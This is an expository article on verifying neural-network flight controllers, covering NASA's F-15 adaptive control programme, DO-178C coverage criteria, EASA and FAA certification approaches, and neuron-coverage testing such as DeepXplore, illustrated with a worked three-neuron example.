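# Verifying neural-network controllers that learn before or during operation: coverage criteria, testing of the finished controller, and their limits

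## Controllers that learn, and why ordinary testing does not fit them

A neural-network controller is software that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Its behaviour comes from training, not from formulas that an engineer wrote. Researchers have built or proposed such controllers for aircraft, cars, industrial processes and power grids. Verifying one means gathering evidence that the machine will behave acceptably under its control. Much of the early work came from aviation, especially from a NASA programme that flew neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter from 1999 onwards. Software testers, control theorists and specialists in mathematical proof have since worked on the problem.

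Testing flight software normally relies on a document that states what the program should do, and on the program staying the same after it is tested. Training a network makes that specification less clear, and if the network keeps learning in flight, the program no longer stays the same.

### Feedback loops and neural networks

Suppose a pilot asks for the nose of an aircraft to rise at five degrees per second. A gyroscope measures how fast it is actually rising, and the controller uses the difference between the two rates, called the error, to set how far a surface on the tail moves. The aircraft responds, the gyroscope measures again, and this feedback loop repeats many times a second. In control engineering, the physical system being controlled (here, the aircraft) is called the plant, and the plant and controller together are called the closed loop. The loop matters for testing because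 each command changes the next sensor reading, so a small mistake in one command may die away over the next few cycles or grow.

Conventional controllers multiply the error, its running total and its rate of change by fixed numbers called gains. As Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, gains that are too high make the controller over-correct until the machine oscillates, and gains that are too low leave it sluggish or even unstable. For decades, engineers have had good mathematical methods for choosing fixed gains.

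A neural network replaces or supplements that arithmetic. It consists of units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A training algorithm adjusts the weights. In supervised training, the algorithm has examples of inputs paired with the outputs an engineer wants, and it changes the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to those. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries commands on the plant or a simulation of it, receives a score for what happens instead of the right outputs, and adjusts the weights to raise the total score.

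Later sections use a controller with three neurons for calculations because it is small enough to work through by hand. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, represent the pitch rate the pilot asked for and the rate the gyroscope measured, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The neurons use the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

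h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

u = h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3

The command u is a fraction of the tail surface's full travel, so the requirement is |u| ≤ 1. For x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, the neurons give h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.4. The command is then 0.2 − 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. This is within the limit, so the controller passes the test for this pair of inputs, which is one of infinitely many possible pairs.

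### Fixed and online-learning controllers

A fixed controller is a neural network whose weights engineers freeze permanently after training. In an online-learning controller, an algorithm called the learning rule keeps changing the network's weights or structure while the machine is running.

Many authors call a fixed controller's training "offline". Here the word means only that training ended before use. It does not refer to offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a stored log of past decisions without trying new ones. A network that learned by trial and error in a simulator and then had its weights frozen is a fixed controller, but it was not trained by offline reinforcement learning.

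Gain scheduling is an older way of adapting that involves no learning. Engineers work out sets of gains in advance for many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer looks up the set that applies. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that each set is an ordinary fixed controller that engineers can test at its own flight condition. He calls gain scheduling the most prevalent adaptive technique in flight control, and reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had by then certified no controller that truly learns. The main argument for accepting the difficulties of online learning is that engineers cannot work out gains in advance for every way a wing might break.

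### The F-15 system

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was an attempt to keep a damaged aircraft flyable, and it used both kinds of network. The aircraft was an F-15B with canards (extra control surfaces ahead of the wings) and no mechanical link between the stick and any control surface.

The first design relied on stability and control coefficients, which measure how much a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes when something else changes. Examples are how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) increases, or when the tail surfaces move. The right coefficients give a controller a usable model of the aircraft. Williams describes the design in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*. A pre-trained network took in speed, flow angles and surface positions and output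 baseline coefficients, acting as a compact look-up table. A conventional optimal controller used those coefficients to solve an equation for the best feedback gains, then moved the surfaces so that the aircraft would follow a reference model of good handling.

A second branch ran alongside to catch changes. An algorithm estimated the coefficients from the aircraft's actual motion, compared them with the pre-trained network's values and passed on the differences, flagging whether each estimate was trustworthy. An online network called a Dynamic Cell Structure learned only from the differences flagged as valid. It was designed to supply corrections to the baseline according to flight condition. A Dynamic Cell Structure stores what it has learned as a set of points, each representing a region of flight conditions, and computes its output for a new input from the nearest point. Learning moves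 the points, can add new ones and changes the strength of the links between them, so the network may end a flight with a different structure than it had at take-off.

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) includes an unusually concrete sample specification for the pre-trained part. It sets out eight inputs and 44 output values, with a maximum error of 15% in any coefficient and an average error below 5%. It covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6, but no landing configuration. Software clipped any input outside its range to the nearest limit, so at 3,000 feet the network would have received an altitude of 5,000 feet.

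NASA stopped estimating coefficients in its second design, which Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe. Reference models turned the pilot's stick movements into the roll and pitch rates a well-behaved aircraft would have. A simplified model of the F-15, run backwards, then gave the control-surface deflections that should produce those rates. That model began with constant coefficients for a single flight condition, so it was bound to be somewhat inaccurate, and more so after damage. Conventional feedback corrected part of the resulting error, and three small online networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, further corrected the commanded acceleration.

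These were Sigma-Pi networks, which multiply their inputs together in various combinations and then take a weighted sum of the products. Every 0.0125 seconds the learning rule changed the weights by

ΔW = −G · (U_err · B + D) · Δt

where U_err is an error signal computed from the gap between wanted and actual rotation, B is the list of products, Δt is the time step and G sets the speed of learning. D is a damping term that restrains the growth of the weights. NASA's summary of the design calls it "direct adaptive" because it reduces the error without any attempt to find out the cause. A jammed tail surface and a badly modelled wing look alike to this rule. That is convenient in an emergency, but it also means that the system produces no diagnosis for a tester to check.

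### Building it right and building the right thing

Verification checks whether software follows its design, while validation checks whether it does what its users need. An error in the F-15 programme illustrates the difference. Its engineers trained the first network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. According to Williams, nobody realised this until after the 1999 flights, when the mismatch explained the poor pitch handling pilots had experienced. Estimates from later flights put one pitch coefficient more than 50% away from the network's value.

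The sample specification calls for a test on data separate from the training data. If the engineers had drawn both sets from the same square-nozzle database, the network could have passed with a perfect score, because both sets would have contained the same error. When NASA revived the programme in 2001, the team left the error in place to find out whether the online branch could correct it.

### What ordinary testing assumes

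Ordinary testing assumes that the program is a fixed function, that a written specification defines what it should do, that there is an oracle (such as a formula, an older program, or a person with a checklist) for deciding whether a given result is right, and that test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. None of these four assumptions holds perfectly even for conventional software, but there they hold well enough to rely on.

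A controller with constant weights satisfies the assumption of a fixed function. The same input gives the same output next year, provided the weights are copied correctly into the aircraft, which Mackall and colleagues list as something to check. Learning in service violates this assumption because it changes the weights. Suppose a learning rule moves the last weight of the three-neuron controller from 0.5 to 1.2. Wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, h3 is zero and every earlier test gives the same result as before. At x1 = x2 = 1, however, the command goes from 0.5 to 1.2 and breaks the requirement. The earlier test results are still correct for the controller as it was before the change, but they may not hold for the new one.

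Specialists have disagreed about how serious this problem is. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby lists among the obstacles to approval that an adaptive controller is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. Jacklin and colleagues report the opposite view, that learning software is perfectly deterministic if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. That is strictly correct, since the learning rule itself does not change, but it is of limited help to testers because, as Jacklin and colleagues also note, a crew may switch learning on or restart it during a flight. The output then depends on the starting weights and every sensor reading since. A tester could treat that whole history as the input, but there are vastly more possible histories than single readings. Jacklin and colleagues consider the real task to be showing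 that learning settles repeatably, fast enough and without instability.

A neural-network controller is hard to specify even when its weights are fixed. The F-15's pre-trained network was meant to reproduce an aerodynamic database, and the written requirement was a tolerance around the database's values. Meeting a tolerance on coefficients does not show how the aircraft will fly, so the sample specification also required tests of the whole control loop. Engineers were to shift the inputs in small steps, for example by up to two degrees in angle of attack, and to change three important coefficients by +100% and −50%. Handling had to remain acceptable in every test. Online learning makes the requirement itself hard to write. Jacklin observes that the standard measures of how far a control loop is from instability have no settled meaning when the gains keep changing, and that even basic matters,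 such as whether learning should run all the time or only when the pilot enables it, must be settled first.

Engineers can write requirements for a controller that learns. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a formal test plan for the second F-15 design in which every absolute requirement had its own procedure and a pass-or-fail verdict. But many of those tests concerned data buses, configuration files, agreement between the software and hardware versions, and what happened when the network disengaged. Ordinary methods work well for such requirements, but meeting them does not show whether the network will learn the right correction for a failure that nobody simulated.

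For a fixed network, the database serves as a partial oracle. Where it has an entry, the right coefficient is known as accurately as the data allow, and Mackall and colleagues consider pre-trained networks easier to verify for this reason. Between entries, a tester can only look for unexpected jumps. A database also can't show whether an aircraft handles well. Pilots traditionally rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), and Gupta, Guenther and colleagues call the rating highly subjective. They looked for a numerical substitute by matching the aircraft's response to a simple standard model. The match was good for the undamaged aircraft in simulation and worse for the damaged one after the network had adapted, which is the case where an oracle would be most useful.

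A tester cannot check a learning controller by comparing its weights with a reference set, because many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Jacklin shows this with a neuron that has six inputs. Determining its weights takes at least six independent observations, but in flight the sensors often supply related readings, such as those from two accelerometers on the same wing. The tester therefore has to judge the behaviour of the control loop instead.

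Choosing the test conditions is also difficult. A fixed network can do well on average and badly in part of its range, and Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not show adequate training over the whole flight envelope. Testing at more points helps if the range of use is known. However, an online-learning controller is meant for conditions that nobody planned for. NASA's flight programme could not damage an aircraft for a test, so its software imitated failures, for instance by holding the right tail surface at its normal setting or two or four degrees to either side. These choices were sensible and safe, but they were only a few points from what Jacklin calls infinite sets of conditions, and real damage could be worse than any of them. Simulation can cover more conditions, but someone must then show that the simulator is accurate in the violent, nonlinear situations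 for which flight data are scarce.

### How research had responded by 2018

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed the field after deep learning had revived it. They searched six digital libraries, found 950 distinct papers, and kept 27. Following the references in those 27 brought the total to 83 papers, published between 2011 and 2018, 68 of them in 2016 or later. Four discussed only general ideas, and the other 79 fell into five groups by main contribution.

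| Main aim of the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making a network's decisions understandable | 31 |
| Robustness to wrong or maliciously altered inputs | 17 |
| Proving or otherwise assuring safety properties | 13 |
| Tolerating hardware and software faults | 11 |
| Measuring and ensuring test completeness | 7 |

Only the 13 papers on safety properties and the seven on test completeness bear directly on how much testing is enough or what can be proved. Many of the rest concerned image classifiers, not controllers. Zhang and Li compared the papers with IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. They found little work on making test results repeatable, and none on defining a test configuration precisely or guarding against a single cause that disables several networks at once.

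Their review covers fixed networks better than networks that keep learning. It notes that a network that keeps training in operation needs checking at run time. However, its search terms included "deep learning" and "autonomous agent" but not "adaptive control", the name under which most of the aircraft work had appeared.

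## What assessors ask for: evidence about the process and evidence about the product

An assessor deciding whether an aircraft may fly with a new controller can look at two kinds of evidence. Process-oriented evidence concerns how developers built the software and how thoroughly they carried out the prescribed checks, such as design reviews and measurements of test coverage. Product-oriented evidence concerns how the finished controller's behavior compares with stated requirements and operating conditions. One test campaign can supply both, because it can record the controller's response at each test point (product) and the share of the code that the tests ran (process).

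Some writers use these words differently. Mackall and colleagues, for example, use "process verification" to mean checking that a project has adequate plans and trained staff.

### How developers assure ordinary aircraft software

Approval of conventional aircraft software relies heavily on process. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept it as the way to show that airborne software complies with their rules.

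The amount of work depends on what would happen if the software failed. Engineers assign each piece of software a design assurance level (DAL). Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for failures with no effect on safety.

Developers begin with requirements for the software, break them into more detailed ones, and write code to meet those. They record the links so that an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Developers then write tests from the requirements, including tests of abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among these conditions.

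The tests are written first, from the requirements. While they run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute, so that developers can find code the tests missed. A missed line may mean that someone forgot a test or left out a requirement. It may also be code that nobody asked for, which the developers must then remove or justify.

The required test coverage depends on the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every decision in the code, such as an "if", must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that when a decision combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

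Suppose an adaptive controller contains the instruction "if the pilot has enabled learning AND the sensors are valid, start learning". The instruction has two conditions, each true or false, so there are four possible tests.

| Test | Pilot has enabled learning | Sensors are valid | Learning starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | No |
| 3 | False | True | No |
| 4 | False | False | No |

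Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 4 together give full decision coverage, because the decision comes out once as yes and once as no. But if the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, tests 1 and 4 would still pass, and the controller would start learning from faulty sensors as soon as the pilot enabled it. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sensors, tests 1 and 3 differ only in the pilot's choice, and the outcome changes both times. With OR in the code, tests 2 and 3 would both fail. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

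According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded commercial aircraft crash has resulted from a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it wrong readings. The software met its requirements, but those requirements were dangerous. DO-178C gives good evidence that code meets its requirements, but developers have to establish by other means that the requirements are right.

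### Why one test can cover a whole network

The code that runs the three-neuron controller is a short loop with one "if" statement, which sets a neuron's sum to zero when the sum is negative.

The test from the previous section, x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, gives the three sums 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. These include both positive and negative values, so the "if" condition is true for some sums and false for others. The loop also both repeats and finishes. This one test therefore achieves 100% statement and decision coverage. It also achieves 100% MC/DC, because each decision contains only one condition.

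Changing the last weight from 0.5 to 1.2 makes the controller break its limit at x1 = x2 = 1, as before. The same test gives a command of 0.68, so it passes and coverage is still 100%. If all the weights were replaced with random numbers, the code would be the same, and any test that made one sum negative and another positive would still give 100% coverage. The F-15's pre-trained network used tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. Outside the mathematics library, the code for such a network has no such "if", so any input gives full coverage with any weights.

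Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise conclude that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage of a network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that measuring this coverage cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient training data. In ordinary software, code that no test has run suggests that the program may do something nobody asked for. In a network, unwanted behaviour comes from the values of the weights, and the code that uses them runs in every test.

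Tracing code to requirements fails for a similar reason. Cofer notes that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to particular requirements. For example, no one could trace the last weight of the three-neuron controller, 0.5, to a requirement.

Code coverage is still worth measuring because it can help expose mistakes in the loop, in the scaling of sensor readings or in the logic that switches learning on and off. But the DO-178C measurements provide almost no evidence about what a network has learned. Researchers have tried applying coverage to neurons instead of code, including with a neuron-level version of MC/DC.

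### NASA's 2002 guide

NASA engineers faced this problem on the F-15. The guide by Mackall and colleagues keeps the ordinary software life cycle and adds checks for networks at each stage. It treats the code and the training separately. Testers can examine the code with traditional methods, including tests based on its internal structure, but they need other evidence for the training.

At the requirements stage, reviewers check that the specification describes the learning algorithm, the network's layout, the training data, the acceptable error and the rule for stopping training. At the design stage, they check whether the algorithm has become stuck at a local minimum, a set of weights that is better than its close neighbours but worse than others further away. They also check whether inputs with very different ranges have hidden an error. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from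 0 to 100,000, the computed error can round to zero even though the network has learned badly.

The guide's rule of thumb for the amount of training data is to divide the number of weights by the acceptable error. The three-neuron controller has six weights on its inputs and three on its outputs, so an acceptable error of 1% requires 9 ÷ 0.01 = 900 examples. Nine hundred examples all from level cruise would satisfy this rule but leave the network untrained for a climb, so Mackall and colleagues separately require data that cover the whole domain.

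Assessors also ask for a sensitivity analysis. Engineers calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes, and how fast that rate changes, to find unexpected jumps between training points. The guide includes a sample test set with points between the training points. For one coefficient, the training data include sideslip angles (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side) of 2 and 5 degrees, and the test data include 3.5 degrees. The training values are 0.000371 and 0.00093, and the expected test value is their average, 0.00065. The other test points at that angle of attack follow the same pattern. Such a test can show that the network interpolates smoothly, but no test drawn from the training database can show that the coefficient is right for the real aircraft.

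Validation then moves through four test beds: a simulation on an ordinary workstation, which is the cheapest, two simulators with increasing amounts of real flight hardware, and finally the aircraft. Testers do as much as possible on the cheaper ones and save the others for problems that need them, such as timing on the flight processors. They also check stability margins, the effects of component failures, and how the system behaves when its processors are overloaded. Pilots evaluate the system as well.

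The guide has much less on learning in flight, and Mackall and colleagues acknowledge that it is not comprehensive. For the Dynamic Cell Structure, they suggest comparing different versions of the software, inspecting graphs of the output, testing each module's code and examining the whole boundary instead of only its corners and midpoints. They also want testers to measure how long the network takes to adapt and to check any proof that the learning rule is stable. These checks could catch coding errors and obviously strange behaviour, but they do not show how many learning histories a tester should try.

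### Writing down what a result establishes

An assessor may end up with a coverage report, an error measured on test data and a stability proof, and no common way to say what they add up to. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, proposed writing every verification result in the same form:

P(S ⊒ R | A) = p

S is the program and R is the specification used to check it. The symbol ⊒ means "refines". S refines R if, for every input R covers, S gives an output R allows. A is the assumption behind the result, and p is the probability that S refines R if A is true.

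For the three-neuron controller, let R be the requirement that |u| ≤ 1 for all pairs of inputs. The single test described earlier establishes only a much weaker requirement, R′, that |u| ≤ 1 at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6. For R′, p is 1 as long as the test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. To say anything about R, the tester must also assume that the tested inputs represent all the others, which Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition". Even then, p will be below 1. A mathematical proof can give p = 1 for R itself, but its A includes the assumption that the mathematics describes the real system correctly.

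A coverage score can at best support A, by making it more plausible that the tests represent the untested cases. It doesn't give a value of p for any requirement. MC/DC can provide some of this support for ordinary code, but covering a network's inference code provides almost none.

A high p gives little assurance if A is doubtful. Suppose tests in a simulator give p = 0.999, but there is only a 90% chance that the simulator is accurate enough. The evidence then supports a probability of about 0.90 (0.999 × 0.9) that the aircraft will meet the requirement. The true probability may be higher, since the controller might still work if the simulator is wrong, but the tests provide no evidence that it would.

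Sheldon and Mili also wanted to combine results from different methods. They give this example:

P(S ⊒ (R1 ⊔ R2) | A) = P(S ⊒ R1 | A) × P(S ⊒ R2 | A)

The join R1 ⊔ R2 is the specification that contains every requirement of R1 and every requirement of R2. The equation is correct under the stated assumption that meeting R1 and meeting R2 are statistically independent.

It is hard to defend the assumption that a neural network meets each requirement independently, because the same weights, trained on the same data, determine whether it meets all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training database is wrong, and that the network meets each of two requirements with probability 0.99 if the database is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The overall probability of meeting each requirement is then 0.941, and multiplying gives 0.885 for both. This is slightly too pessimistic, because failures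 tend to occur together, and the correct figure is 0.907 if the database is the only link between the requirements.

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each requirement gives too optimistic a result when requirements conflict. For example, faster learning may help a controller recover from damage in time but make oscillation more likely. If two requirements each have a 0.95 probability of being met and never fail together, the probability of meeting both is 0.90, slightly below the 0.9025 that multiplication gives. The error can grow with the number of requirements. For 20 requirements at 0.95 each, multiplication gives 0.36, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

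Multiplying probabilities of failure in the same way is a more dangerous mistake. Two networks that learned from the same faulty database could fail together every time one of them fails. If each fails 5% of the time, both could fail on one occasion in 20, whereas multiplying the probabilities gives one in 400.

The equation also requires A to be the same throughout. A simulator test assumes that the simulator is accurate, while a stability proof might assume a limit on how fast the aircraft's behaviour changes. Before combining the two results, an assessor has to restate each under both assumptions, and both are less likely to hold together than either is alone.

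Sheldon and Mili expected such equations to apply to adaptive programs too, but left most of the work for later. The difficulty is deciding what S is. It could be the controller with its present weights, but then the result applies only until the next update, which in the second F-15 design came 0.0125 seconds later. If S is instead the learning rule together with its starting weights, the result still applies after updates, but someone has to show that R holds for every history of sensor readings the rule might receive.

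### Whether product evidence can stand on its own

Code coverage is weak evidence, but assessors still have reason to examine the process as well as the finished network's behaviour, because evidence about behaviour depends on process. A test result is useful only if the tested weights are the ones on the aircraft, the expected answers are correct, and the simulator and test tools work. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, holds that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. In Sheldon and Mili's notation, the support for A often comes from process evidence.

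Assessors arguably need process evidence only for steps whose results nobody checks independently. EASA accepts this argument for tools. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it works properly. EASA's guidance treats training software similarly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must qualify the training environment if they want to rely on it as evidence, but EASA would prefer them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network. If an engineer can prove that the three-neuron controller never exceeds its limit, it does not matter how its weights were produced.

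I find no equally good reply for the data.

Flight is often the only later check on the expected answers in a test set. The F-15's engineers, for example, discovered their square-nozzle error only after flying. Training data also matter where tests are sparse, because the network's behaviour between test points depends on what it learned from those data.

How much process evidence an assessor needs therefore depends partly on the size of the problem. Cofer proposed starting with level D software and small networks. Level D software would need only ordinary testing against requirements and a description of the network, its data and its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. He thought small networks with a few numerical inputs of known range could be approved up to level A, if developers justified the absence of unintended behaviour with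 formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. In some simple systems, developers could round every input to a value in the training set, so that the network never had to interpolate. Cofer did not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet these demands yet.

### EASA's proposals

EASA's approach starts with the learning process. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes the agency as saying that assurance should shift towards the data, the learning and its verification. EASA sees the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data that was not used in training. EASA calls its answer to this challenge "learning assurance".

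The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is organised around the development process, but a developer could not satisfy it with process evidence alone. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must document how they collected and prepared the data, and keep enough records to trace each version of a network back to its training run. They must also produce evidence about the network itself, including numerical bounds on how well it generalises and tests of its response to small disturbances. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the ODD.

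The 2024 guidance does not allow learning in service. Training takes place offline, and the aircraft carries a fixed network under configuration control. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no machine-learning components at levels A or B. That rules out most networks with direct authority over an airliner's control surfaces, even if their weights never change.

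On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), and that it includes supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA's summary presents the proposal as a general framework that could later extend to more areas of aviation, and does not mention learning in service. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September EASA had not yet published its responses and a second proposal was still to follow.

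EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and concepts) and Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention learning in service either. Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in service, since a network trained that way can still be a fixed controller.

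### The unfinished industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. The new standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

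In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE limit the standard's first issue to supervised offline learning, up to level C, and list the exclusion of online learning among the ways it limits risk. A second issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EUROCAE has scheduled a report for June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, but lists no comparable report on controllers that keep learning in service.

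Regulators have disagreed about the draft's emphasis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network instead of on evaluating the network they deploy. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with safety depending on agreed error thresholds. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can follow a prescribed process to set a threshold and then measure the network against it.

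### The FAA's approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first approvals will concentrate on learned AI. The FAA has therefore postponed the question of online learning and has not said what evidence would be enough to approve it.

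In an early application, Collins Aerospace proposed a compact neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The software is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper, the document it uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not lower the assurance level. A fixed network can therefore fit into the existing approval system, but an adviser that a pilot can ignore is much easier to approve than a controller that moves the tail.

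In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed characteristics of a trained network for which it expects developers to write requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues give six:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it
- expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
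- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

Five of these concern the network's outputs, and the last concerns the data. Sensitivity is easy to calculate for the three-neuron controller. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the command by 0.01 when x1 + x2 is below 1, and by 0.015 when it is above 1. A requirement could set a maximum for the ratio of the change in command to the change in input, and an engineer could check it without knowing how the network was trained.

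Another approach, called Overarching Properties, replaces prescribed development steps with an argument for three conclusions: that the defined behaviour is what people need, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this approach to machine learning in a report for the FAA. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assess one system against both the Overarching Properties and EASA's process objectives. The third conclusion is the hard one to establish for a neural network, because nobody can point to the extra part and remove it. The developer has to argue about behaviour over the whole ODD instead.

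A separate FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, appeared in June 2026 and covers work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations are not rules, and the report's abstract does not address learning in service.

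### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, US medical-device law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. It can then make changes that stay within the plan without applying for approval each time. FDA guidance allows plans to cover both changes that the software makes automatically and changes that people install.

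This works best when a manufacturer retrains a network every few months and can test each new version before releasing it. The second F-15 design changed its weights 80 times a second, so nobody could have tested each version before it moved a control surface. To apply the same idea to such a controller, a regulator would have to approve in advance both the limits on the weights or commands and the software that enforces those limits in flight.

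## Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise

A single test can run all of a network's code, so researchers have instead measured coverage using the outputs of its neurons, which vary with the input. Tests that produce a wider range of neuron outputs presumably exercise more of the network's behavior. The field has grown quickly since 2017, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers. Most of this work assumes that greater coverage makes testers more likely to find errors, but the review lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

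### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the first of these measures, neuron coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. The formula in the paper has "for all x", but the definition in words makes clear that a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds t on at least one test. The measure takes little computation, because a tester only has to run each test once and record which neurons exceeded t. On most of the networks Pei and colleagues tried, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

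With a threshold of zero, three tests are enough to activate every neuron of the three-neuron controller:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The first three tests give 100% coverage, and their commands all satisfy |u| ≤ 1. The fourth activates no new neuron, but its command is two and a half times the limit. Its input lies outside the range of 0 to 1 that the controller was built for, so it could arise only from something like a scaling error in the sensor software. If the software clipped its inputs, as the F-15's did, the network would receive (1, 0) instead and the command would be 1.

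Tests can also reach full coverage and miss a fault inside the range. In the version of the controller whose last weight has moved from 0.5 to 1.2, a test at (0.6, 0.5) activates h1 and h3 and produces a command of 0.22. A test at (0.5, 0.6) activates h2 and h3 and produces a command of 0.02. Both tests pass, and together they give full coverage, but they miss the fault at (1, 1), where the command is 1.2.

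Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their program, DeepXplore, picks a neuron that no test has activated yet and changes an existing input in small steps, each in the direction that raises the neuron's output fastest. To recognise a wrong answer without a human label, it runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for an input on which they disagree. For classifiers, it searches for an input x that maximises

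Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

where the sum runs over every network k except j. F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, the class on which all the networks agreed at the start. The first two terms push network j away from the others. Only the last term, the output of the chosen neuron n, concerns coverage, and λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms. Additional rules keep the inputs realistic, for instance by allowing only changes in lighting.

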